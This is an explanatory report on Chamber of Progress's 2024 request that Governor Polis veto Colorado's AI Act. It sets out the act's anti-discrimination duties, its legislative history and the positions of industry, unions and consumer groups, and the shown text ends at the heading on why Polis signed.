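# Chamber of Progress's 2024 call for Governor Polis to veto the Colorado AI Act

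## What did the Colorado AI Act require, and how did it reach the governor?

On 10 May 2024, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry trade association, asked Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, to veto Senate Bill 24-205. The bill aimed to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Polis signed it a week later, "with reservations".

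SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, was set to become the first US law to protect consumers from high-risk AI across a wide range of uses, according to *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, a notice from the consumer advocacy group Consumer Reports. The legislature later delayed the act and replaced it in May 2026.

### Which decisions and systems the law covered

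The law's reach depended first on the kind of decision a company was making, and then on the technology. The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* defines a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. So a lender could be making a consequential decision by approving a loan at a much higher interest rate, as well as by refusing one.

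The act defined a high-risk AI system as one that, in use, makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI system's output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome, so having a person sign off on the decision did not exempt the system. The legislature excluded systems meant for narrow procedural tasks and systems that only look for patterns in past human decisions. It also excluded eighteen listed technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and chatbots with a policy against harmful content, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Systems that did neither were not high-risk anyway, so the list mainly served to reassure companies.

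The Act targets algorithmic discrimination, which it defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected trait. The protected traits are age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status and any other trait that state or federal law protects. Because the definition includes "impact", it covers a system that applies one rule to everybody but whose results fall harder on one group. The word "unlawful" limits it to differences that the law forbids. The definition excludes a company's use of a system to test for its own bias or to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

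The act imposed duties on developers, which build AI systems or intentionally and substantially modify them, and on deployers, which use high-risk AI systems, as an employer or a bank might. A company could be both. A deployer also became a developer if it deliberately changed a system it had bought and so created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

### Reasonable care and the duties attached to it

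The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care, starting on 1 February 2026, to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers' duty covered only risks from the uses they intended and contracted for. The act did not define reasonable care, but it created a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sued a company that had met the law's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general had added, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

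Most of those requirements concerned information. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's foreseeable uses, its known harmful uses, and its known limitations, including risks of discrimination, and summarize the kinds of data used to train it. They also had to explain how they had tested the system and tried to reduce bias, and how a person should monitor it in use. As far as feasible, they had to give deployers enough information to carry out their own assessments.

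The act required a developer to publish a statement, on its website or in a public inventory, describing the types of high-risk AI systems it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. If the developer's own testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination, or if a deployer credibly reported that it had, the developer had to notify the attorney general and every known deployer of the system within 90 days.

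Deployers had the longer list:

- A risk management programme, which the deployer had to review and update regularly. Its adequacy depended on the deployer's size, the systems and data involved, and recognised guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.
- An impact assessment for each system or comparable group of systems, at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It had to cover the system's purpose, its data, its performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against that risk.
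- A yearly review to make sure that no system was causing algorithmic discrimination.
- Notice to the consumer, before the decision, that a high-risk AI system would make it or weigh substantially in it, with a plain-language description of the system.
- After an adverse decision, the principal reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and a chance to appeal. A human had to be able to review the appeal if that was technically feasible. The deployer could withhold an appeal where it was not in the consumer's interest, for instance where delay might endanger a life.
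- A website statement on the systems in use, the management of their risks, and the information the deployer collected.
- A report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination.

The act also required any business offering consumers an AI system to interact with, such as a customer service chatbot, to tell them that it was AI, unless a reasonable person would find that obvious. This rule applied even if the system was not high-risk.

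The disclosure duties did not require a company to reveal trade secrets or information protected by other laws, and a developer could also withhold information if disclosing it would create a security risk to the developer. A deployer that withheld information on these grounds had to tell the consumer and state the basis for withholding it.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees could skip the risk management programme, the impact assessment, the yearly review and the website statement if it met several conditions for as long as the system was in use. It could not train the system on its own data, and any further learning by the system had to draw on data from elsewhere. It had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed and pass on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to use reasonable care and meet every duty owed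 directly to the person facing the decision. Developers had no exemption for size.

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 24-205, and a violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection statute. The law gave consumers no new right to sue, though they kept any claims they had under other laws. A company had a defence if it could prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised risk management framework.

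### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a software firm sells a credit-scoring model to a Denver car-loan company that has 200 employees and is not a bank. Under the act, banks and credit unions counted as compliant if regulators already examined them under AI rules at least as strict as the act's own.

Before anyone applies for a loan, the software firm gives the lender documentation, including the kinds of data used to train the model and where the model might disadvantage a protected group. The firm also describes the model on its website. The lender sets up a risk management programme, completes an impact assessment and posts a statement on its website.

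An applicant then asks for a loan. Before deciding, the lender tells her that it will use a scoring model in the decision, what the model is for and how to contact the company. The model gives her a low score, and a loan officer reviews her file, relies on the score and turns her down. Although a person made the final choice, the score was a basis for it, so the model was a substantial factor and all the duties apply.

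The lender now has to give her the main reasons for the refusal, including how much and in what way the score contributed, what type of data the model processed, and where the data came from. If the model counted someone else's missed payment, she can have the record corrected. She can also appeal, and the appeal must allow human review if that is technically feasible.

Suppose also that the lender's yearly review shows the model has been unlawfully discriminating by rejecting applicants of one ethnic group at a higher rate, with no justification the law accepts. The lender has 90 days to notify the attorney general. If it also sends the software firm a credible report, the firm has 90 days to inform the attorney general and every other lender it knows is using the model. The refused applicant cannot sue either company under SB 24-205, but she can still bring a claim under existing discrimination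 law.

A lender with 30 employees that used the model exactly as sold could have skipped the programme, the assessment, the yearly review and the website statement, provided it met the remaining conditions. It would still have had to give the applicant notice, its reasons and a chance to appeal.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, sponsored the bill. The Sum & Substance, a Colorado business news site, reported in *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) that Rodriguez had worked with Connecticut state senator James Maroney on identical bills for their two states. The two senators meant the bills to serve as a framework that other states or the federal government could adopt.

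Rodriguez introduced the Colorado bill on 10 April 2024, four weeks before the end of the session, in a considerably broader form than the one Polis signed. The introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* had a section on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. From January 2026, developers would have had to document how they trained and tested each model, its architecture and its number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). They would also have had to explain the model's capabilities, limits, main design choices and data sources to companies building on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a detailed summary of the content used in training. The section exempted models under a free and open-source licence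 if the developer also published their parameters, and it also protected trade secrets.

That section was removed, along with requirements that developers mark AI-generated images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and that deployers tell consumers when content was synthetic. The remaining provisions dealt with discrimination in consequential decisions. On the Senate floor on 3 May, Rodriguez conceded that "this bill started with a much broader scope of technologies being contemplated", The Sum & Substance reported.

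| Subject | Introduced, 10 April 2024 | Signed, 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | No separate rules |
| AI-generated content | Marking by developers, disclosure by deployers | No rules |
| Start of the main duties | 1 July 2025 | 1 February 2026 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general alone |
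| Time to fix a violation | In the first year, 60 days after notice, where officials thought it warranted | No set period; a defence for companies that find and cure violations |
| High-risk AI system | Developed and marketed, or modified, for consequential decisions | Any AI system that makes one or is a substantial factor in one when deployed |
| Substantial factor | A "key factor" in a human's decision | Assists in the decision and can alter its outcome |
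| Rights after a refusal | None | Reasons, correction, appeal |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | No exemption | Partial exemption, with conditions |
| Banks and insurers | No special treatment | Compliant if subject to specified rules of their own |
| Protected information | Trade secrets and other confidential or proprietary information | Trade secrets and information protected by law; for developers, also security risks |

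Some of the changes favoured the industry. Legislators removed whole categories of technology from the bill and gave companies seven more months to comply, but they also lowered the threshold for covering the systems that remained. Under the introduced text, a company could argue that nobody had designed or sold its software for hiring or lending, but under the signed text coverage depended on how the software was actually used. Legislators also added the rights to reasons, correction and appeal, which gave individuals the most direct benefit.

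The bill passed the legislature two weeks after leaving the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record of the bill, shows that the committee approved it 3–2 on 24 April and that the full Senate passed it on 3 May, after three postponements on the floor. The House took it up the same day. A House committee voted 7–4 to advance it on the evening of Saturday 4 May, less than two hours after the hearing began, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). The full House passed it on 8 May, the last day of the session, according to the Office of Legislative Legal Services' *2024 Digest of Bills* (2024).

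The Sum & Substance reported votes of 28–7 in the Senate and 41–22 in the House, and both match the official record. The Senate first passed the bill 23–11 on 3 May. The 28–7 vote came on 8 May, after the House had amended the bill. All 35 senators accepted the amendments, and 28 then voted for the amended bill. LegiScan, a separate legislative tracker, lists the same counts in *CO SB205* (2024).

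The plan for Colorado and Connecticut to act together collapsed as the Colorado bill approached its final votes, when Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto Maroney's bill if it reached him. If Rodriguez continued, Colorado would be going first, alone. Polis's administration was among those urging a task force instead of regulation, but Rodriguez pressed on. The Sum & Substance reported that one argument for continuing was that the attorney general's office would have more than a year to take comments and write rules before the bill's duties began.

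The presiding officers of both chambers signed the bill on 13 May, and it went to Polis that day. Three days earlier, Chamber of Progress had asked him to veto it.

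## What did Chamber of Progress argue, and does the text of the law bear it out?

Adam Kovacevich launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021 as a "center-left" coalition of technology companies, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). He had led Google's policy and external affairs team and worked for Democrats in Congress. The coalition's first backers included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Uber. Kovacevich said it would work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change as well as technology policy.

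By the time of the Colorado bill, Chamber of Progress's members included Amazon, Apple and Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use* (Cho, 2024), published in The Hollywood Reporter that June. Kovacevich told Axios that the companies contribute money but have no seat on the board and no vote on policy. The group repeated in an August 2024 press release, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, that its partners cannot vote on or veto its positions. So its view of SB 24-205 was not necessarily shared by every company that funded it.

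Chamber of Progress (2024) urged Polis to veto the bill in a letter of about 500 words, signed by Kouri Marshall, its director of state and local public policy for the central region. Most of the wording came from testimony against the bill that Chamber of Progress (2024) had submitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee a month earlier, on 15 April, five days after the bill was introduced. Marshall also signed the testimony, which made the same main arguments in a different order. Legislators rewrote much of the bill between the testimony and the letter, and some of the letter's claims fit the earlier version better.

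### Disclosure and smaller companies

Marshall first argued that the bill's disclosure duties would hurt innovation by discouraging "smaller platforms" from trying new approaches, because companies would have to reveal "essential business intelligence to competitors and customers". Marshall wrote that the duties "may" have a deterrent effect, then in the next sentence that the bill "will" discourage smaller platforms. Marshall named no company or product at risk.

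The law's text gives little support to this argument as it applies to a small company that buys its software. If the company had fewer than 50 employees and met the exemption's conditions, the partial exemption removed most of the paperwork and left mainly its duties to the person facing the decision.

The argument is much stronger for small companies that build software, because the law had no size exemption for developers. A startup with five employees and a tool for screening job applicants would have had to produce the same kinds of documentation, public statement and reports as a company the size of Google. Some of that work takes about as long in a small firm as in a large one, so it would use a larger share of the small firm's staff time.

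Under the signed text from the Colorado General Assembly, a small platform that built a system only for its own use did not have to write the developer's documentation unless an unaffiliated company also used the system. But a deployer that trained a system on its own data lost the small-company exemption. A rental website with 20 employees that built a tenant-scoring model from its own records would therefore have had to meet all the deployer duties. This is probably the best example of the burden Marshall described, though it does not appear in the letter.

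The act exempted research, testing and development done before a company put a system on the market or into use, except for testing under real-world conditions. A company could train and discard any number of models without disclosing anything, but it could not rely on the exemption once it tried a model on actual applicants. It also had to prove that its work qualified. The exemption only partly addresses Marshall's argument about experiments, since a company might still drop an idea early because of the duties that would follow a launch.

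Marshall also predicted harm to "the entire AI ecosystem", at both the "model level" and the "application level". That overstates the reach of the signed act. Apart from the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI, its requirements applied only to high-risk AI systems, so it did not require a film recommendation service to write any documentation. Chamber of Progress had told senators in April that the bill was designed to address discrimination from high-risk AI systems, but its letter to Polis does not mention that limit.

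The phrase "model level" fit the bill as introduced, which had a separate section on general-purpose models. After legislators removed that section, the maker of such a model could arguably still have been covered if a customer used it in a consequential decision, because the definition in the signed law depended on how the model was used. But the maker's duty of reasonable care extended only to uses it had intended and contracted for.

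In August 2024 Chamber of Progress (2024) endorsed a California bill, AB 2355, that required political advertisements to disclose AI-created media, so the group did not object to every disclosure rule. The endorsement is consistent with the Colorado letter because such a label doesn't reveal how a company built its model.

### Training data and business secrets

The letter's most specific claim is also the one the signed text most directly contradicts. Marshall objected to "requiring online platforms to disclose data used to train their AI systems" on their websites, arguing that this would expose business strategies and so stifle competition. The signed act did not require any company to publish its training data. It did require companies to describe various kinds of data to various audiences, and those requirements had changed since the bill was introduced.

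| Who would receive the information | Introduced bill | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers of a high-risk AI system | The type of data used to train it | "High-level summaries" of the type of data used to train it |
| Companies building on a general-purpose model | The type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained and selected them | No separate duty |
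| The public, from developers of high-risk AI systems | Nothing about data | Nothing about data |
| The public, from developers of general-purpose models | A detailed summary of the training content | No separate duty |
| The public, from deployers | Nothing about data | The nature, source and extent of the information the deployer collected and used |
| The attorney general, on request | The developer's documentation, if relevant to an investigation | The developer's documentation, with no investigation needed |

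Under the signed act, developers would have given information about training data mainly to their own customers. The software firm in the car-loan example could have told the lender that its model was trained on past repayment records, without handing over the records. It would also have had to explain how it checked its data sources for suitability and bias. The attorney general could demand this documentation, but the public could not obtain it under Colorado's open records law, and the firm could mark it as proprietary.

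The developer's website statement did not have to mention data at all. The deployer's statement is closer to what Marshall complained about, because it had to set out "in detail" the information the deployer collected and used. A lender that had trained a model on its own customers' files might have had to describe those files, though not publish them. It is unclear how full the description had to be, since the act required a statement "summarizing" these matters but also required them "in detail". The attorney general had the power to settle this by rule.

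A company could also leave trade secrets out of all these disclosures. But information can be commercially sensitive without meeting the legal definition of a trade secret, and that limit mattered to the industry. The bill as introduced in the Colorado General Assembly would also have let companies withhold any "confidential or proprietary information," but legislators removed those words.

Consumer, labour and civil rights groups had pressed for that change. After the law passed, thirteen of them, including the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, explained their position in the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They had considered the original wording unacceptable because it would have let a company withhold anything it called confidential. They did not think the law required public disclosure of anything that could plausibly be a trade secret, but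 they accepted the narrower exemption as a compromise. The letter does not mention that the change weakened companies' protection for business information, which was Marshall's concern.

Marshall's complaint about websites fitted the introduced bill much better, because that bill required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, although they could have left confidential material out of it. The mismatch probably arose because the group reused old text. Its letter of 10 May repeats the April testimony's paragraph on this point word for word, although legislators had since removed the section on general-purpose models. They had also added a requirement that deployers publicly describe their information, which would have given the group a better basis for its objection.

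### Companies' own work against bias

Marshall wrote that biased results are a problem for developers and deployers as well as users, and that technology companies increasingly pay for internal teams to find and reduce bias. Marshall's only example is Google's Responsible AI Practices, guidelines that cover how to evaluate a model during training and examine the training data. Google was one of the group's first funders and Kovacevich's former employer, but Marshall mentions neither connection in the letter.

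The signed act was not based on an assumption that companies were indifferent to discrimination. It rewarded the kind of work Marshall described by giving a defence to companies that found and cured their own violations. But Google's guidelines are voluntary, and a rejected applicant cannot use them to demand an explanation. The letter cites Google's own web page and gives no results, such as a measured fall in biased decisions. One large AI developer's practices also cannot show much about the landlords, employers and lenders that the act covered as deployers.

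The example is also hard to reconcile with the argument about innovation. A company that already examines its training data and tests its models has done much of the work needed for the documentation the act requires, so the extra burden should be modest. The firms most likely to struggle are small ones without teams to do this work, and Google's practices are not evidence of how the act would affect them.

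In its April testimony, after describing these voluntary efforts, the group thanked the bill's sponsor for "including a safe harbor provision", a rule that shields companies that take specified steps. The testimony does not identify the provision, but it was probably the introduced bill's version of the defence for cured violations. That version required companies to follow a recognised framework, invite feedback and cure a violation within 60 days of discovering it. Legislators kept the defence but changed it. They helped companies by dropping the 60-day limit and adding internal review to the ways a company could discover a violation. They also made the defence harder to use by requiring some of the recognised frameworks to be at least substantially equivalent to the act. The letter to Polis does not mention the defence.

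### Tracing a biased outcome

Marshall wrote that it is "not always possible" to pinpoint the source of a discriminatory outcome or to determine consistently who or what is responsible. The bias may come from human prejudice recorded in the training data, the person who approves an automated decision, or somewhere else. Marshall cited a 2019 Brookings Institution article in which John Villasenor warned that biases can arise within AI systems and then grow as the algorithms evolve.

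The car-loan example shows why this difficulty is serious. Suppose the software firm trains its model on national repayment records, the lender adjusts the model using its own customers' files, and loan officers sometimes overrule the score. If the lender then refuses applicants from one ethnic group more often, the cause could be past discrimination reflected in the national records, the lender's adjustment, or the officers' choices. Neither company can see every step. A law that holds one of them responsible for the result may punish it for the other's mistake.

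SB 24-205 dealt with much of this problem by judging each company on its own conduct. The attorney general did not have to trace the bias to a single source to argue that a company had failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Developers had to document how they had tested for discrimination, and deployers had to keep their impact assessments for at least three years after they last used a system. Those records would have made causes easier to trace, because an investigator could compare the model as sold with the model as used. The difficulty Marshall described is therefore partly a reason for the disclosure duties that the letter opposed.

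Some provisions still required tracing discrimination to the AI system. The introduced bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered a system that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact, whereas the signed act's definition required the system's use to result in it. The duty to report discrimination to the attorney general also depended on cause. A lender with unequal refusal rates might not know whether the model or its loan officers had produced them, or therefore whether the 90-day reporting period had begun. Legislators narrowed this duty for deployers. The introduced bill would have required them to report a system that was "reasonably likely" to have caused discrimination, but the signed act required a report only when they discovered that a system had caused it. Developers still had to report probable cases that they found in their own testing.

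### Existing civil rights law as the alternative

Marshall instead proposed strengthening the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, the Colorado Fair Housing Act and the Colorado Equal Pay for Equal Work Act. Marshall argued that a law about AI alone "ignores offline discrimination" and that people need consistent remedies whether the abuse happens online or offline.

There is a good case for this. A family refused a flat because of its ethnicity suffers the same harm whether a landlord or a scoring program made the choice, and a single rule for both would be simpler and fairer. It would also keep working as technology changed, and nobody would need to argue over what counts as an AI system. Thirteen groups shared part of the concern in the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. Discrimination law generally prohibits discrimination whether or not someone took care to avoid it, and they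 worried that a mere duty of care would suggest a laxer standard for AI. They wanted to add a ban on selling or using discriminatory AI decision systems to SB 24-205, whereas Chamber of Progress wanted Polis to veto the bill.

The main reply is that people cannot easily use a right against discrimination if they do not know how a company reached its decision. The coalition wrote that people often have no idea which companies use automated decision systems, or how they use them. It argued that companies have reasons to keep quiet, because the systems are unpopular, secrecy helps companies avoid legal scrutiny, and outsiders might find that a tool does not work. A job applicant rejected by a person in an interview has some impression of what happened, while one rejected after a score she never saw may not know she has any reason to complain.

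New York City's experience with its law on AI in hiring supports the coalition's concern, though it also shows that requiring disclosure is not enough. According to the coalition, researchers found that companies had almost totally ignored the law. The coalition blamed weak enforcement and a narrow definition that let employers exempt themselves by deciding that a human had the final say. Colorado's broader definition of a "substantial factor" made that harder.

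Colorado could have added a duty to notify applicants to its existing civil rights laws, but Marshall did not propose this or any other specific amendment to the three laws. Polis could also have signed SB 24-205 and still asked legislators to strengthen those laws. The act left every existing right and claim in place, and the special presumption and defence it gave companies applied only when the attorney general sued under it.

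### Changes since April, and what the letter left out

The group's April testimony was warmer than its letter to Polis. In the testimony, the group called the sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, "justly concerned" about discrimination in health, employment and housing, and applauded his attention to social justice. The letter omits this praise and moves the arguments about innovation and competition to the front. It mainly adds the names of the three civil rights laws, which the testimony had referred to only as protections "in the Colorado code".

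Marshall's letter does not discuss how the bill had changed. It omits the partial exemption for small deployers and the later start date, both of which helped the industry. It also omits the new rights to reasons, correction and appeal, although these gave deployers some of their main new tasks.

The letter also leaves out three common business arguments. Marshall did not warn of a patchwork of differing state rules, even though Connecticut's retreat had just left Colorado to act alone. Marshall asked Polis only for a veto, not for a delay or amendments. The letter does not estimate what compliance would cost or how many companies would have to comply. Three months later, when the group opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, it complained in a press release of "burdensome compliance costs" and of uncertainty about which models the bill covered.

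## Who else opposed the bill, and why did Polis sign it?

Chamber of Progress and two other national groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association, wrote to Polis asking for a veto, according to The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill*. Colorado technology groups also objected, while unions and consumer advocates wanted a stronger bill. Polis agreed with much of the business criticism but signed the bill because its main duties would not start until February 2026 and legislators could change them before then.

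### The other requests for a veto

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a national business lobby, wrote to Polis on 7 May, three days before Chamber of Progress did. The bill's final passage was still a day away, so Michael Richards, a senior director at the lobby's technology centre, asked Polis to veto it "should it come before you".

Richards mainly criticised the process, writing that legislators had rushed the bill and that nobody had first analysed where existing law fell short. The U.S. Chamber wanted a detailed review of the effects on businesses and consumers, and then rules only where the review found gaps. Chamber of Progress had named three civil rights laws to strengthen, but Richards named no Colorado law. Richards also did not discuss any particular provision of the bill.

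The complaint about speed was fair, since the bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, later told legislators that the 2024 bill had moved quickly and needed more time for reflection and feedback (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). But Rodriguez borrowed heavily from Maroney's Connecticut bill, which took months to write and drew on input from interested groups, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*.

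Richards also warned about the effect on small businesses, citing the U.S. Chamber's 2023 report. The report found that nearly a quarter of small businesses used AI to increase their profits, and projected that 39% would use AI tools within a year. These figures do not show how many used AI for the decisions the bill covered. A bakery that used AI to plan its orders would have had no duties under the signed act. Richards mentioned spam filters as an example of established AI, but the signed act excluded them unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision. Richards said that small firms feared litigation and the cost of following a patchwork of state laws. The signed act limited the litigation risk by letting only the attorney general sue. Polis later made the patchwork one of his main objections.

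The Consumer Technology Association, which runs the CES trade show, also urged Polis to reject the bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) confirms. The Consumer Technology Association (2024) had already sent Rodriguez a much more detailed letter of opposition on 24 April, addressing the bill as introduced. Legislators met some of its objections before Polis signed, but not others:

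- It argued that developers could not list every task a general-purpose model might perform. Legislators removed that section.
- It warned that public statements about a system could help attackers. The signed act let developers withhold information that would create a security risk.
- It thought "substantial factor" too broad a test for a high-risk system. Legislators made the test broader still.
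- It called "reasonable care" vague, because a precaution that is reasonable today may be inadequate once the technology changes. The act kept the standard, though companies that met its specific requirements gained a presumption in their favour.

The association's objection to the reporting duty was stronger. A developer might be unable to judge whether a customer's report of discrimination was credible, because the facts could be confidential. One customer's misuse of a system also did not mean that others were misusing it. In the car-loan example, the lender might have caused the discrimination by adjusting the model to its own customers. If the lender sent the software firm a credible report, the firm would still have had to alert every other lender it knew was using the model. Those lenders might then spend time investigating a problem they did not have.

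BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, raised the same objection in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses and proposed changes rather than asking senators to reject it. Legislators took its advice to drop the general-purpose section but not its advice to drop the reports. They also rejected its narrower definition of "consequential decision", which covered only whether a person is eligible for something and gets it. Under that definition, the act would probably not have covered a lender that approved a loan but charged one group more for it.

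### Objections from Colorado's technology groups

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies in the state, wrote to Polis on 16 May, the day before he signed the bill. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the association, like the U.S. Chamber, called the process rushed. The association also objected specifically to the bill's definition of AI and to the right of appeal.

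It argued that the definition was broad enough to describe all software. An unsigned critique that the Senate committee received in April had argued that it would even cover a toaster, because a toaster infers how long to heat the bread from the position of a dial. The breadth mattered less than this example suggests, since a toaster does not help decide who gets a job. But a broad definition could matter for a lender that had used a simple scoring formula for decades. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of a Denver company called Thumper AI, told the committee that legislators probably did not mean to regulate such older methods, which are easier to explain than newer AI.

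The association also objected that consumers could appeal any refusal "simply because it was adverse", since they would not know whether discrimination had caused it. This was largely correct for refusals in which a high-risk system had played a substantial part, because the act did not require applicants to show any sign of discrimination before appealing. Applicants rarely have such evidence, so requiring it would have made the right to appeal almost useless. An appeal could also correct an ordinary mistake, such as a missed payment that belonged to somebody else. The cost to companies would have depended on how many people appealed, and the association's letter, as the Sun reported it, included no estimate.

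The Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group, which had more than 1,400 members, sent people to testify against the bill. Its founder, Dan Murray, told The Colorado Sun after the signing that members still opposed the law but hoped legislators would work with local startups on it.

In testimony, Cerkovnik criticised the bill as both too strict and too weak. Thumper AI had released an open-source model, meaning one that others can download and adapt, and Cerkovnik argued that the introduced bill would in effect ban such releases in Colorado. This was an overstatement, because the bill's general-purpose section partly exempted open-source models, though other duties could still have applied. Cerkovnik also complained of "giant loopholes". The introduced bill excluded systems meant for a "preparatory task", so a lender might have claimed that a discriminatory credit score was only preparation for a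 loan officer's decision. Legislators later removed that exclusion but kept another that worried Cerkovnik, for "narrow procedural" tasks, which an employer might try to apply to software that summarises CVs.

TechNet, a national network of technology executives, gave senators a memo about the benefits of AI. Its examples included Google's wildfire tracker, a tool that describes images for blind people and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. None of these makes decisions about a person's job, loan or home, so they are poor evidence against a law on high-risk systems. A more relevant example was HireVue's software for matching candidates to vacancies, which could well have counted as high-risk. TechNet said one customer had used it to hire more women, but gave no figures. Ruthie Barko, a regional executive director at TechNet, told The Sum & Substance after the signing that amendments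 had improved the bill but left most of the industry's concerns unresolved.

Polis also heard criticism from within his own administration. Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology said the bill contained measures that "may not be feasible or effective", The Gazette reported. But Beth Rudden, chief executive of the technology company Bast AI, called the bill "pragmatic and necessary" and said it would hold developers accountable for unethical actions.

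### Positions in the lobbying register

Most of the large technology companies listed in lobbyists' reports on SB 24-205 were not openly opposing the bill. Lobbyists in Colorado report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill, and FastDemocracy, a private legislative tracker, reproduces their reports on this one.

| Organisation | Reported position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposing from 7 May |
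| Consumer Technology Association | Opposing from 23 April |
| Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce | Opposing from 16 April |
| Colorado Technology Association | Amending from 18 April |
| TechNet | Amending from 16 April |
| Google and Microsoft | Amending from 19 April |
| Uber | Amending from 17 April |
| Salesforce | Amending from 1 May |
| Amazon and Meta | Amending or monitoring, depending on the lobbyist |
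| Colorado AFL-CIO | Opposing from 12 April, amending from 4 May, monitoring from 6 May |
| AFT Colorado | Opposing from 13 April, amending from 6 May |
| Teamsters Local 455 | Opposing from 12 April, monitoring from 8 May |
| Consumer Reports | Supporting from 1 May |

Amazon, Google, Meta and Uber had all funded Chamber of Progress, yet none of them reported opposing the bill. Apple, another member, does not appear in the register. Chamber of Progress took a harder line than these companies did in their own names. The register does not show whether they disagreed with the group, whose funders have no vote on its positions, or preferred to let a trade group make the unpopular request.

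Groups that reported their position as "amending" could also have strong objections. The Colorado Technology Association and TechNet both reported that position while criticising much of the bill. Chamber of Progress is not in the register, although it submitted testimony and asked Polis to veto the bill, so a group's absence does not mean it stayed out of the debate.

### Unions and consumer advocates

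Several unions opposed the bill at first, but unlike the business groups, they probably thought it was too weak. The register does not include reasons, but labour groups had joined consumer and civil rights groups in pressing for narrower protection of company secrets. The unions also began to change position on 4 May, when a House committee amended the bill, and continued to do so as the House amended it further. One Colorado AFL-CIO lobbyist left the old "opposing" entry open alongside the newer ones, so the register can make the federation look more hostile than it was by the end. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, however, reported opposition on 3 May and never changed its position.

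Later statements support this explanation. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a June press release from House sponsor Manny Rutinel's campaign, Manny for Colorado, quotes a Colorado AFL-CIO consultant praising the law for promoting equity and transparency at work. In December, the three unions in the table joined the Consumer Federation of America (2024) and other groups in a letter welcoming Colorado's steps toward "careful AI regulation".

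In April, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, had argued for a stronger bill. It warned in testimony that companies could avoid the bill as introduced by adding a disclaimer to their marketing or having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. A rejected applicant who did not know about the software could hardly challenge the company's claim to be exempt.

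Legislators adopted several of the group's proposals. They widened the definition of substantial factor and gave people a right to reasons for decisions and a chance to correct their data. They also required companies to send notices directly to consumers in plain language, in the languages the company normally used for business and in formats accessible to people with disabilities, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024). They did not let individuals sue, and they did not require independent auditors to carry out impact assessments.

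Matt Scherer, the group's senior policy counsel, told The Colorado Sun after the signing that the bill's enforcement was very weak, its small-business exemption was "way too broad" and its trade-secret exemption was still open to abuse. But he thought the bill was as good as could be expected, given that it "basically has its origins" in model legislation by a human resources technology company.

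That company was Workday, whose products the law might cover. The Center for Democracy & Technology had told senators that key parts of the bill's first three sections matched Workday's model legislation almost word for word. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both accounts can be true, because Rodriguez drew on the Connecticut bill. Workday's head of public policy, Chandler Morse, congratulated Polis and hoped other states would follow the law as a common approach. Workday sells the same software nationwide, so it has good reason to prefer a single standard, particularly one it helped to write.

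Attorney General Phil Weiser's office had also told legislators that the bill lacked enough guardrails, The Sum & Substance reported. His office, which would enforce the law, was therefore at odds with Polis's administration, which wanted a task force instead. By June, Weiser was publicly praising the law as "a new standard for AI governance".

### Polis's decision to sign

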